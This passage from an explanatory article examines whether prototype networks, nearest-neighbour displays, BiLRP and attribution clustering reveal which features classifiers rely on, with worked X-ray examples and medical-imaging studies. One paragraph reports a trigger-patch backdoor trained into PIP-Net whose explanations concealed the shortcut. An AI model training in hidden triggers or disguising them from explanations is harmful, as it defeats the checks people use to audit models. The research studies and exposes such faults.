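The experiment shows that high accuracy is no evidence that the prototype pictures describe what the network responds to, because very different pictures can lie close to the same point. If a headlight can replace an eye, the network may be responding to something the two share, such as a bright round shape, which is less specific than the picture of the eye suggests. People would notice the cars, but they could easily miss a substitution of one bird for another. The experiment doesn't show that an unaltered ProtoViT's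 explanations are wrong, since that network does not match birds to cars and each of its prototypes is part of a training photograph of the right species.

PIP-Net, another prototype network, isn't vulnerable to this kind of substitution because it has no stored patches to replace. Baniecki and Biecek attacked it differently, using images of skin lesions and X-rays of bones. They trained it to change its diagnosis whenever a small coloured patch appeared in a corner, while keeping its internal representation of the image close to what it would have been without the patch. In one version for skin lesions, the patch changed 91% of the diagnoses, while accuracy on images without it fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. In many cases, the explanation highlighted parts of the lesion and not the patch.

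This shows that a built-in explanation can hide a shortcut, but here the training procedure rewarded hiding it. Ordinary training does not reward this, so the experiment with compressed photographs is better evidence of what could happen without an attacker. Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototypes are useful for visualising and questioning a network, but give no stronger guarantee of correct reasoning than explanations added to an ordinary network.

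### How many prototypes settle the answer?

Even if every prototype meant what it appears to mean, a user would normally see only the few with the highest scores. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, demonstrate the problem with a classifier that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins:

| Prototype | Score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
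|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, and the explanation with one prototype is that the bird has a royal penguin's beak. Suppose another photograph has the same scores except for 6 on the emperor's beak and 7 on the neck patch. The royal's beak is still the top prototype, at 8, but the totals are now 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the classifier would answer emperor with the same explanation it gave for royal.

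Soria and colleagues therefore look for a sufficient set of facts about the input's representation, meaning that any other input for which the same facts hold must get the same class. They call this set an abductive latent explanation. The simplest way to find one is to add prototypes to a list one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. Every unlisted prototype must then score between zero and the lowest score on the list. After each addition, the method gives the unlisted prototypes whichever scores in this range would most favour a rival class, and it stops when no rival can win.

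In the penguin example, if the list contains only the royal's beak, every other prototype could score up to 8. In the worst case, the totals are 216 for emperor and 120 for royal, so the list doesn't guarantee that the classifier answers royal. Adding the emperor's neck patch, which scores 3, limits the remaining three prototypes to at most 3. The worst case is then 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, which guarantees the answer. The neck patch belongs on the list even though it is a feature of the other species, because its low score limits the remaining scores.

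Real networks need much longer lists. Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven collections of images, and the average list ranged from 9 prototypes for handwritten digits to 897 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with 25 for car models and 239 for bird species. Each class started with ten prototypes, and only the digits had an average list shorter than that. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all explanations of the original ProtoPNet kind are misleading.

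That conclusion depends on requiring the method to rule out every combination of scores within the limits, including combinations that no real photograph would produce. Shorter lists might be enough in practice. An unusually long list might also be a warning of misclassification, since correctly classified cars needed 12 prototypes on average and misclassified ones needed 141.

Soria and colleagues also tried to shorten the lists with geometry. If a patch is very close to one prototype, and that prototype is far from a second, the patch can't be close to the second. Using such facts about individual patches reduced the average explanation for CIFAR-10 from 41 items to 9. For birds, it lengthened the average explanation to more than 10,000 pairs of patches and prototypes. For misclassified birds, the average explanation contained all 98,000 possible pairs.

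Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways. These are the results for bird species, using lists that start from the highest score:

| Network | Accuracy | Average length of a sufficient list |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 81.4% | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
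| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |

PIP-Net does well partly because of how it scores patches. The scores of all prototypes for one patch must add up to 1, so if one prototype scores 0.9, the others total only 0.1. Its weights are also never negative, and most are zero. Even so, the length varies a lot between photographs, with an average of 18 and a standard deviation of 38. The networks also have different numbers of prototypes. ProtoPool's average of 67, for example, is about 30% of its total.

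A sufficient list of prototypes explains how the prototypes lead to the prediction, but not how the network matches the photograph to the prototypes. If a network relied on image compression to make those matches, the method would still produce a complete and mathematically correct list of bird parts.

### Attempts to make prototypes more meaningful

Researchers who design prototype networks have largely accepted that a network's measure of similarity can differ from human judgement. An early paper, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), proposed keeping ProtoPNet and adding a second explanation for each prototype. Researchers have since tried to change what the prototypes represent.

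*PIP-Net* (2023) attributes the difference mainly to earlier networks constraining their prototypes only by class. The extra terms in ProtoPNet's loss, for example, reward a patch for being close to any prototype of the right class, whether or not the two look alike. PIP-Net is instead trained to match two altered versions of the same image patch, such as versions with changed colours, to the same prototype. This teaches the network to ignore the kinds of alteration its developers thought to include.

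Schlinge and colleagues built QuanProto, an open-source collection of 22 measures, 13 of them new, and used it to compare three such designs, ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. One measure counts the prototypes that score at least a tenth as high as the top one for a given photograph. For photographs of birds, an average of 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes met this threshold, compared with 168 of ProtoPool's 205 and 68 of the 858 that PIP-Net used. PIP-Net was also the most accurate of the three, and its prototypes changed least when the researchers altered the brightness, colour and sharpness of the photographs.

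But PIP-Net's prototypes overlapped with the background more than ProtoPNet's did, so stable prototypes, like stable clusters, may reflect the wrong features. Most of the measures of prototype quality also cover only the five highest-scoring prototypes per image, because users see only a few. ProtoPNet has more than a thousand active prototypes per photograph, so these measures leave out most of the evidence it uses.

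Schlinge and colleagues also tested Chen and colleagues' method for removing background prototypes after training. When they applied it to ProtoPNet, accuracy on birds fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, and they infer that background prototypes still played a significant part in its decisions. This evidence is weak, because the fall was smaller than the variation between training runs, and accuracy didn't fall at all on a different dataset, which shows animals against varied backgrounds.

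The most recent design, Kim and Ha's *Engram Memory Network* (2026), aims for prototypes that look more like the input. Kim and Ha observe that matching patches works well for birds, whose parts are easy to line up, but often gives poor matches for the varied photographs in CIFAR-10. Their network stores whole training images with their labels and works in three stages:

1. It converts the input into a list of numbers and compares this with the stored images.
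2. It mixes in the representations of the images that match best, and repeats the comparison several times.
3. It uses the result both to predict the class and to reconstruct the input, and it shows the stored images that contributed most.

Having to reconstruct the input makes the network more likely to keep visual details that don't help it to classify. Another loss term encourages it to rely on about three stored images at a time. This could make short explanations more complete, but the term controls only the average over a batch of images, so a particular prediction may still depend on many more.

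Kim and Ha report that their network scored 17% better on average than ProtoPFormer, an earlier prototype network, for visual similarity between inputs and prototypes across five image datasets. In a test much like Hanawa and colleagues' subclass test, it scored about twice as high as ProtoPFormer. Its average accuracy was 87.6%, the highest of the networks they compared. However, settings that raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 97.4% made the explanations somewhat worse.

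A closer visual match makes an explanation more plausible, but it wouldn't have exposed the fault in Hoffmann and colleagues' networks, whose prototypes already looked like the right parts of the right birds. Reconstruction might not have helped either, because a representation that preserves more of the image can also preserve a tag or compression artefacts.

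## Why does resemblance not settle which feature the model used?

The prototypes in Hoffmann and colleagues' networks looked convincing because the matched birds really did have similar heads and wings. Their photographs also had the same compression, which nobody could tell from the pictures. Lists of neighbours and descriptions of clusters have the same weakness, for a simple reason:

1. Images that resemble each other usually share many features.
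2. A display of similar images doesn't show which of those features made the network place them close together.
3. A sound classifier and a faulty one can therefore produce the same display.

Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis.

The first premise is most likely to hold in the datasets that produce shortcuts. A classifier can learn to use a tag as a shortcut only if tagged knees usually have arthritis, and in that case most of them also have narrowed joints.

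*Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) warns that people are unlikely to accept a similar case as an explanation if they can't understand why it counts as similar. With X-rays, doctors seem more likely to accept one too readily, because the narrowed joints give them an obvious reason for the similarity.

### A worked example with 100 X-rays

Take a training set of 50 arthritic and 50 healthy knees, in which the tag matches the diagnosis in 48 of each 50:

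| | Tag | No tag |
|---|---|---|
| Arthritic | 48 | 2 |
| Healthy | 2 | 48 |

Suppose one classifier's representation contains only the state of the joint, and another's contains only the tag. On new X-rays with the same pattern, the joint classifier would be right every time and the tag classifier 96% of the time.

Now give both classifiers an ordinary input, an arthritic knee with a tag. In the joint classifier's representation, all 50 arthritic training knees are at the same point as the input. They tie for nearest, so the retrieval system picks among them at random, and 48 of them have the tag. In the tag classifier's representation, the 50 tagged knees tie for nearest, and 48 of them are arthritic. The chance that a random nearest neighbour has both features is therefore the same:

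$$P(\text{both}\mid\text{joint classifier})=\tfrac{48}{50}=0.96=P(\text{both}\mid\text{tag classifier})$$

An observation is evidence for one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. This neighbour is equally probable under both classifiers, so seeing it should not change how likely we think each one is.

Showing more neighbours helps less than one might expect. The chance that ten neighbours, drawn without replacement, include no exception is

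$$\frac{48\times47\times\cdots\times39}{50\times49\times\cdots\times41}=\frac{40\times39}{50\times49}\approx0.64$$

In the other 36% of cases, the ten neighbours do show which classifier was used. An arthritic knee without a tag could only come from the joint classifier, and a healthy knee with a tag only from the tag classifier. But at most two of the ten X-rays would be of these kinds, and the reader would have to notice them.

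*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) tests the consistency of neighbour explanations, meaning how often inputs matched to the same example also get the same prediction. This test wouldn't distinguish the two classifiers. Both would get a perfect score, because each gives the same prediction for all the X-rays at a given point.

### When the representation contains both features

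Real networks usually keep more than one feature. Suppose a third classifier's representation contains both the joint and the tag. For an arthritic knee with a tag, 48 training images match the input on both, and all of them rank ahead of any exception. The ten nearest neighbours would therefore never include an exception, whichever feature the final layer uses.

Something close to this happens with real medical images. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) studied 20 networks that produce representations of tissue images for classifiers to use. One dataset contained 20,400 images of lymph nodes from two hospitals, which stain and scan tissue differently. It had 5,100 images for each combination of hospital and diagnosis (tumour or normal), so the hospital gave no information about the diagnosis.

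If neighbours were random, about a quarter would match an image on both hospital and diagnosis. In the neighbourhoods that Grisi and colleagues used, 86–93% did, even though they had excluded images from the same slide. The first neighbour that matched on only one of the two had a median rank of about 149. With lists of 11 neighbours, 54–90% of images, depending on the network, had no neighbour that could help separate the hospital's influence from the tumour's.

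The spurious feature in this dataset had no correlation with the label. Balancing the data stops a spurious feature from helping the classifier predict the label, but it doesn't make the nearest neighbours more informative if the representation already contains both the spurious feature and the intended one.

### A conflict case separates the classifiers

Now give the first two classifiers a healthy knee with a tag. These are the probabilities for a single random nearest neighbour:

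| Nearest neighbour | Joint classifier | Tag classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no tag | 0.96 | 0 |
| Arthritic, tag | 0 | 0.96 |
| Healthy, tag | 0.04 | 0.04 |

One neighbour is enough to identify the classifier 96% of the time. Three are always enough, because only two training images show healthy knees with a tag.

The predictions also differ ("healthy" from the joint classifier and "arthritic" from the tag classifier), so most of the new information comes from the choice of input. The neighbours can still help to explain an error. For example, a classifier might misdiagnose a healthy knee because the image is blurred, but neighbours that are all tagged arthritic knees would suggest that the tag was responsible.

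Some misclassified images are natural conflict cases, so their neighbours can be more revealing than those of correctly classified images. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) predicted each image's cancer type from its nearest neighbours in the representations of ten networks. When the prediction was wrong, they checked which hospital the neighbours with the wrong label came from. For two types of cancer with images from five hospitals, a fifth of these neighbours would be expected to come from the same hospital as the misclassified image if the hospital didn't matter. For the network Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

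### Closeness and use can come apart

In the example so far, whatever makes two X-rays close also determines the answer. Suppose instead that the last hidden layer contains two numbers. The first is 10 if there is a tag and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if the joint is narrowed and 0 if not. The final layer uses only the second number, so this classifier ignores the tag.

An arthritic knee with a tag is at (10, 1). It is a distance of 1 from a healthy knee with a tag, at (10, 0), and 10 from an arthritic knee without a tag, at (0, 1). Its nearest neighbours will therefore nearly always have tags. But removing the tag would not change any prediction, so it would be wrong to conclude from the neighbours that the classifier relies on the tag.

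Such imbalances arise in ordinary training. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learnt to output two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. Its outputs for both were perfect on new data, and its final layer computed them in the same way. But the easy feature accounted for more than half of the variation in the last hidden layer, and the hard feature for only about 5%. When the researchers plotted the inputs along the directions of greatest variation, the inputs formed clear groups by the easy feature and showed little sign of the hard one.

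If a knee classifier used both an easy feature, such as a tag, and a hard one, such as a subtle narrowing, the neighbours might reveal only the tag. This bias towards easy features could also hide a shortcut if the spurious feature were the harder one to compute. It arises partly because networks tend to learn easy features first. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the two but did not close it.

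Other measures of similarity don't necessarily solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues report that cosine similarity gave similarly biased results in the experiments from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). They don't conclude that studying representations is useless. The easy feature did affect the network's output, so the similarity results were correct but incomplete.

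Two classifiers can also give identical answers but have different neighbours. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, and showed that networks with the same outputs can have different internal representations. These representations can differ in which inputs they place close together. A change in the neighbours after retraining therefore does not prove that the classifier has changed its rule.

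### Splitting a similarity score into pairs of features

If the display doesn't show which shared feature produced the similarity, one option is to calculate it. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for this called BiLRP. It scores pairs of parts, one from each image, rather than the parts of a single image as an attribution map does, because similarity depends on both images.

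The calculation is easiest to follow when the representation is a linear function of the features. Let $x_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the first image and $x'_{j}$ that of feature $j$ in the second, and let $W_i$ be the list of numbers that one unit of feature $i$ adds to the representation. The dot product of the two representations is then a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{similarity}=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\,(W_i\cdot W_{j})\;x_i\,x'_{j}$$

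Take two X-rays, each with one unit of tag and one unit of narrowing. In network A, the tag adds (3, 0) to the representation and the narrowing adds (0, 1). In network B, the tag adds (1, 0) and the narrowing adds (0, 3). Both networks give the X-rays a similarity of 10, but for different reasons:

| Pair of features | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Tag and tag | 9 | 1 |
| Narrowing and narrowing | 1 | 9 |
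| Tag and narrowing (both ways round) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

A deep network isn't linear, so BiLRP uses layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues used to trace cluster membership back to pixels:

1. For each number $k$ in the first image's representation, it divides that number among the image's pixels. Pixel $i$ receives the share $R_{ik}$.
2. It does the same for the second image, where pixel $j$ receives the share $R'_{jk}$.
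3. For each pair of pixels, it multiplies the two shares and adds up the products over all the numbers in the representation:

$$\text{contribution of }(i,j)=\sum_k R_{ik}\,R'_{jk}$$

If the shares of each number add up to that number, the contributions of all the pairs add up to the similarity score. Eberle and colleagues proved that they add up exactly for rectifier networks, a common type, when the network has no bias terms (constants added at each layer). Two images of 128 by 128 pixels have about 268 million pairs of pixels, so they grouped the pixels into patches and drew lines between the patches that contributed most.

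One test of BiLRP used a problem with a known answer. A network learnt to count the matches between the digits of two six-digit sequences, so a correct explanation should connect only the matching digits. BiLRP came closer to this than three simpler methods did, but its accuracy depended on a setting whose best value was small but not zero. Different values could be compared in this test because the correct explanation was known, which is not the case for real images.

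In photographs, BiLRP often connected the parts a person would expect, such as the eyes of two birds. But in one pair of pictures that each showed a large animal, the similarity came mainly from a small white calf at the side of the first picture.

Eberle and colleagues also compared two networks on the same pair of astronomical tables, which came from early printed books and had identical contents. One network, which they had designed for the task, matched the digits. The other, a general image network, failed to distinguish digits from one another and based part of the similarity on the tables' borders. A historian who saw only the two tables side by side could not have told which features each network had used.

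Researchers have since applied BiLRP to text, according to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025).

### X-rays that are similar because of their labels

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, used BiLRP to look for shortcuts in foundation models, which are large networks on which developers build many different classifiers. These models learn without labels for the eventual task. The figures below come from the 2024 preprint.

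Their medical example used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP that its developers had trained further on medical images and captions. Kauffmann and colleagues combined X-rays from two sources:

| Source | COVID-19 | No COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 0 | 2,597 |
| A public collection on GitHub | 342 | 193 |

A simple classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's representations to detect COVID-19 had an accuracy of 88.6% on test images, averaged over the two classes. It wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 14% of the healthy test images. These errors included ten of the 25 healthy GitHub images (40%) and none of the healthy NIH images. With so few GitHub images, the true error rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, but the contrast with the NIH images is clear.

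BiLRP showed that the model rated pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients as similar mainly because both had text printed on them, not because of anything in the lungs. Both patients did have the disease, so a doctor comparing the two X-rays would have had no reason to object to the match.

This case is especially instructive because the classifier really did compute its answer from similarities. It was a linear support vector machine, whose score can be written as

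$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\big(\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(x_i)\big)+\theta$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is PubMedCLIP's representation of the new X-ray, $x_i$ is a training X-ray, $\alpha_i$ is its weight and $\theta$ is a constant. An explanation that listed the training X-rays with the largest terms in this sum would be faithful to the calculation, unlike a retrieval system added to an ordinary network. It would still not show that the similarities came from printed text. Faithfulness about which examples counted is therefore not enough to establish which features did.

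Kauffmann and colleagues also produced attribution maps for the classifier itself, which showed that evidence against COVID-19 came mainly from markings in the upper right corner of the X-rays. The markings on healthy GitHub X-rays differed from those on NIH X-rays, which made up most of the healthy training images. The researchers think this difference is why the classifier so often got the GitHub images wrong. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not report removing the markings and measuring the errors again.

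### The same lorries, matched for different reasons

The evidence from photographs of lorries is stronger because Kauffmann and colleagues altered the images. They compared CLIP with two other foundation models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, on two photographs of dustcarts, each with a text logo in the lower left corner. The similarity between the photographs came largely from the logo in CLIP, but from the vehicles in SimCLR and Barlow Twins.

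They then trained classifiers on each model's representations to recognise eight types of lorry and van, and tested them before and after adding a similar logo to every test photograph. For comparison, they included a network trained with labels in the usual way:

| Representation | Original photographs | With logo |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
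| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

With the logo, "dustcart" made up 55% of the CLIP-based classifier's wrong answers, compared with less than 15% for each of the other classifiers. This is good evidence that the CLIP-based classifier had learnt to treat the logo as a sign of a dustcart. But the shortcut had a limited effect, since it still got four out of five photographs right.

Kauffmann and colleagues then removed the parts of an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. Removing five of them raised accuracy on the photographs with logos to 85.0% and left accuracy on the originals almost unchanged, at 85.2%. Removing 20 reduced both to 81.2%.

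In a similar experiment on 16 types of fish, BiLRP showed that the foundation models matched photographs by the people holding the fish. CLIP matched faces, and the other two matched bodies. Kauffmann and colleagues also tested the models on only photographs containing people, and balanced the classes so that the presence of a person gave little information about the type of fish. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins, and from 86.2% to 84.2% with the network trained on labels.

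The researchers attribute these shortcuts more to how the models learn than to faults in the data. Printed text and faces often help CLIP match images with captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise when crops come from the same photograph, which is easy when there is a person in the centre. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, notes that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP. A flawed representation can affect every classifier that developers build on it.

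### When nothing in the picture looks wrong

BiLRP can highlight a logo because it occupies one place in an image, but some shortcuts have no location, such as the compression in Hoffmann and colleagues' photographs. Kauffmann and colleagues found another such shortcut in the factory-defect detector, whose missed defects rose from 4% to 26% after the software's image-resizing method changed.

The detector measures an image's pixel-by-pixel distance to photographs of defect-free products. It did well on five of 15 product types, and attribution maps mostly highlighted the real defects, but part of each score came from the background. To find out why, the researchers rewrote each image as a sum of fine and coarse patterns, without changing the detector's output, and calculated how much each pattern contributed to the score. Much of the background's contribution came from very fine patterns,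 such as wood grain or the individual hairs of a toothbrush.

The new resizing method smoothed these patterns away. Distances to the sound products shrank, and defective products began to pass as sound, even though the images had become less noisy. The detector's F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring all the images slightly before training and testing largely solved the problem, giving a score of 0.93.

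A list of nearest neighbours would not have revealed this fault, because the nearest neighbour of a toothbrush photograph is another toothbrush photograph whether the distance measure depends on the toothbrush's shape or on noise too fine for people to notice.

### What neighbours can rule out

Nearest neighbours can still be useful evidence without settling which feature the model used, because they can rule out some hypotheses. The worked example shows which ones.

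The nearest training examples can show that closeness depends on more than one feature. If an image of an arthritic knee with a tag has several close neighbours without one, the representation can't consist of the tag alone. The classifier may still use the tag along with other features, for example by treating either a tag or a narrowed joint as a sign of arthritis.

Second, neighbours can count against the hypothesis that a feature plays no part in the similarity, if they share it more often than the rest of their class does. Suppose that the representation contains only the state of the joint, so that the ten neighbours of a tagged arthritic knee are a random sample of the 50 arthritic training knees. The chance that all ten have a tag depends on how common tags are in that class:

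| Arthritic training knees with a tag | Chance that all ten neighbours have one |
|---|---|
| 25 of 50 | 0.03% |
| 35 of 50 | 2% |
| 45 of 50 | 31% |
| 48 of 50 | 64% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% |

Ten tagged neighbours are strong evidence that the tag affects the similarity if only half of the arthritic knees have a tag, but almost no evidence if nearly all of them do. The more closely a feature is related to the class, the less neighbours can show about its influence, and closely related features are the ones a classifier is most likely to learn as shortcuts.

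The table also suggests an easy improvement, which is to show, alongside the neighbours, how common each noticeable feature is in the whole class. Pezeshkpour and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they found more shared words in BERT's nearest training pairs than in random ones. Without the figure for random pairs, the overlap among the neighbours would have been hard to interpret.

Another option is to skip the uninformative neighbours. For each tissue image, Grisi and colleagues found the five nearest images with the same diagnosis from the other hospital, and the five nearest with the other diagnosis from the same hospital. If the average distances are $d_{\text{diagnosis}}$ and $d_{\text{hospital}}$, the margin is

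$$\frac{d_{\text{hospital}}-d_{\text{diagnosis}}}{d_{\text{hospital}}+d_{\text{diagnosis}}}$$

The margin is positive when images with the same diagnosis are closer and negative when images from the same hospital are closer. For example, distances of 0.3 to images from the same hospital and 0.2 to images with the same diagnosis give a margin of 0.2.

Two of the networks, CONCH and Hibou-L, were equally good by the usual standard. In both, a vote among the nearest neighbours identified tumours with 97% accuracy. But the margin was zero or negative for 22.5% of the images in CONCH and 99.3% in Hibou-L.

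The margins also helped predict which networks would lead to shortcuts. Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each network's representations and gradually strengthened the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in the training data. Networks with higher typical margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.93 on three datasets when the test images came from hospitals in the training data, and between 0.64 and 0.85 when they came from other sources.

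This method finds the informative neighbours only because every image is labelled with its hospital. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't identify a spurious feature that nobody has specified in advance.

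## Can neighbours and clusters expose a shortcut nobody suspected?

An engineer who receives a finished classifier usually has no list of suspected features. Examining the neighbours or clusters has sometimes produced one.

### Starting from the errors

In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on 1,666 sentence pairs to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They rescaled each number in BERT's last-layer representation by its average and spread, so that numbers with a wide range would not dominate the distance. Then, for pairs that BERT got wrong, they retrieved the nearest training pairs by Euclidean distance.

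In one of these errors, the first sentence described a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and the second stated that his feet were not touching the ground. BERT answered "contradiction". The four nearest training pairs, all contradictions, were about two boxers, a woman drinking from a bottle, a woman with dogs and a runner. They had little in common except colour words, which suggested that BERT associated such words with contradiction. Rajani and colleagues checked this with LIME, a method that alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. LIME also gave the colour words high weights.

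The neighbours were informative here because they differed in almost everything else. If they had been tagged arthritic knees, as in the earlier examples, the narrowed joint could also have explained why they were neighbours.

A common remedy for such shortcuts is to add copies of the training pairs in which people have changed just enough words to change the correct label. Adding these copies enlarged the training set to 8,330 pairs, and BERT then classified the pair about the jumping man correctly. But it now misclassified another pair, whose second sentence stated that one man was dressed up for a night out "while the other is not". The four training pairs nearest to this one all contained "not", and three had the label "contradiction". LIME gave "not" the highest weight.

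Rajani and colleagues had not expected the remedy to introduce a new shortcut. They found that "not" occurred in about 37% of the original training set and 60% of the enlarged one, and that accuracy on entailment pairs containing a negation was 10% lower after enlargement. They needed these figures because the retrained model's four nearest neighbours for the jumping man, which also contained negations, were all labelled "entailment". Someone who saw only those neighbours would have guessed the opposite rule.

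To test whether the neighbours mattered to the model, they also removed the 10% of training pairs that appeared most often among the 16 nearest neighbours and retrained BERT. Its performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after removing the same number of random pairs. The frequent neighbours, as a group, therefore mattered more to the model than random pairs, but this doesn't show that colour words or negations were the reason.

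### Clustering the evidence instead of the inputs

Looking at errors doesn't help if the test data contain the same shortcut as the training data, because the classifier will then make few errors. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, introduced a method that uses correct predictions too. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, clusters attribution maps instead of images:

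1. Compute an attribution map for every image of a class, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering.
4. Look at the images and maps in each group, especially groups that stand apart from the rest.

Spectral clustering links each map to its nearest neighbours, then divides the maps into sets with few links between one set and another. To estimate the number of sets, it builds a table called the graph Laplacian, which has each map's number of links on the diagonal and −1 wherever two maps are linked. The number of zeros among the table's eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate sets. Suppose three maps are all linked to one another, and two other maps are linked only to each other. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, so there are two sets. With real maps, a few links usually cross between sets,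 so investigators count the eigenvalues close to zero before a jump to larger values.

Clustering the maps can distinguish between explanations of a classifier's predictions that a display of similar images cannot tell apart. If an X-ray shows an arthritic knee and has a tag in the corner, a faithful map would highlight the joint or the tag, depending on which the classifier relied on.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older, non-deep image classifier that recognised horses in a standard photograph collection. In some groups of maps, the evidence lay on the horse and rider, but in others it lay on a line of text in a lower corner giving the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this source tag. When the researchers removed the tag from such a photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car,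 it classified the car as a horse.

SpRAy doesn't identify which groups are shortcuts, so a person has to recognise that a source tag has nothing to do with horses. Developers can then use a companion method, Class Artifact Compensation, to reduce the model's reliance on the tag, according to the review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*.

### Clusters of important words

Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, adapted the idea to text. They represented each text as a list of numbers, one for each word or word part in the model's vocabulary. They entered the attribution scores of the five words or word parts that contributed most to the prediction, set the rest to zero, and clustered the lists with k-means.

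They first planted a shortcut in a collection of short film reviews. Two special words determined the label whenever they appeared together, regardless of the rest of the review. One cluster contained all 227 test examples with the planted rule for "negative" and nothing else. Clustering BERT's last-layer representation worked just as well.

The two methods gave very different results for a shortcut that the researchers had not planted. They took 2,500 longer film reviews that BERT had classified as negative and formed five clusters. The most important words in one cluster were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". Its reviews contained ratings such as "4/10", which give away the answer without any need to understand the prose. A text search found such ratings in 245 of the 2,500 reviews. The table shows, for each type of clustering, the cluster with the highest precision:

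| What they clustered | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word embeddings | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| BERT's last-layer representation | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Attribution scores | 0.98 | 0.50 |

A random sample of the reviews would have a precision of about 0.10, so the cluster from BERT's own representation would have revealed almost nothing. Finding a planted shortcut is therefore weak evidence that a method would find a natural one, which may be less consistent and harder to separate from the rest of the text.

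However, the attribution scores have to be good. Ebert and colleagues used the size of the gradient for each word, which earlier research had found reliable for detecting such shortcuts in BERT. Integrated Gradients, another popular attribution method, gave poor clusters. Even gradient size missed half of the reviews with ratings, mostly because it had given little weight to their digits. The lists also can't reveal a shortcut that depends on word order, which they ignore, or on the length of a text.

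Two other research groups had already found the ratings by reading reviews. A less obvious pattern appeared in a model that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia. When Ebert and colleagues plotted the attribution lists, they found a dense cluster of comments that began "redirect talk:". Software had generated these comments, which made up more than 1% of the test set. The model apparently treated the phrase as a strong sign that a comment was harmless. The comments did not cluster together in BERT's last-layer representation.

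Ebert and colleagues also tested how sensitive the toxicity model was to the words that the attribution scores ranked highest. Inserting one of the top ten words into a harmless comment raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.41 on average. Words chosen for their statistical association with toxic comments raised it by 0.31, and identity terms that earlier researchers had listed because they suspected bias raised it by only 0.06. The attribution scores therefore identified words that affected this model more than the ones people had suspected. But the test doesn't show that the model is wrong to rely on these words, because a word can matter to a toxicity model for good reasons.

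### Mapping a shortcut from a known attribute

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, cluster the parts of attribution maps that relate to a particular attribute, such as a patient's sex. They compare three models:

- the classifier under investigation
- a reference classifier for the same task, trained on data in which the attribute is approximately balanced
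- a model that predicts the attribute itself.

They divide each image into a grid and rank its regions by their attribution scores in each model. If the classifier relies on the attribute, its ranking should agree with that of the attribute model, even after allowing for what both have in common with the reference classifier. The measure of this agreement is a partial correlation:

$$\rho=\frac{r_{ca}-r_{cr}\,r_{ar}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{cr}^2)(1-r_{ar}^2)}}$$

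Here $r_{ca}$ is the correlation between the rankings of the classifier and the attribute model, and $r_{cr}$ and $r_{ar}$ are their correlations with the reference classifier. Suppose $r_{ca}$ is 0.6. If the other two correlations are 0.8 and 0.75, the result is 0, because the reference classifier accounts for all the agreement. If both are 0.2, the result is 0.58, which suggests a shortcut.

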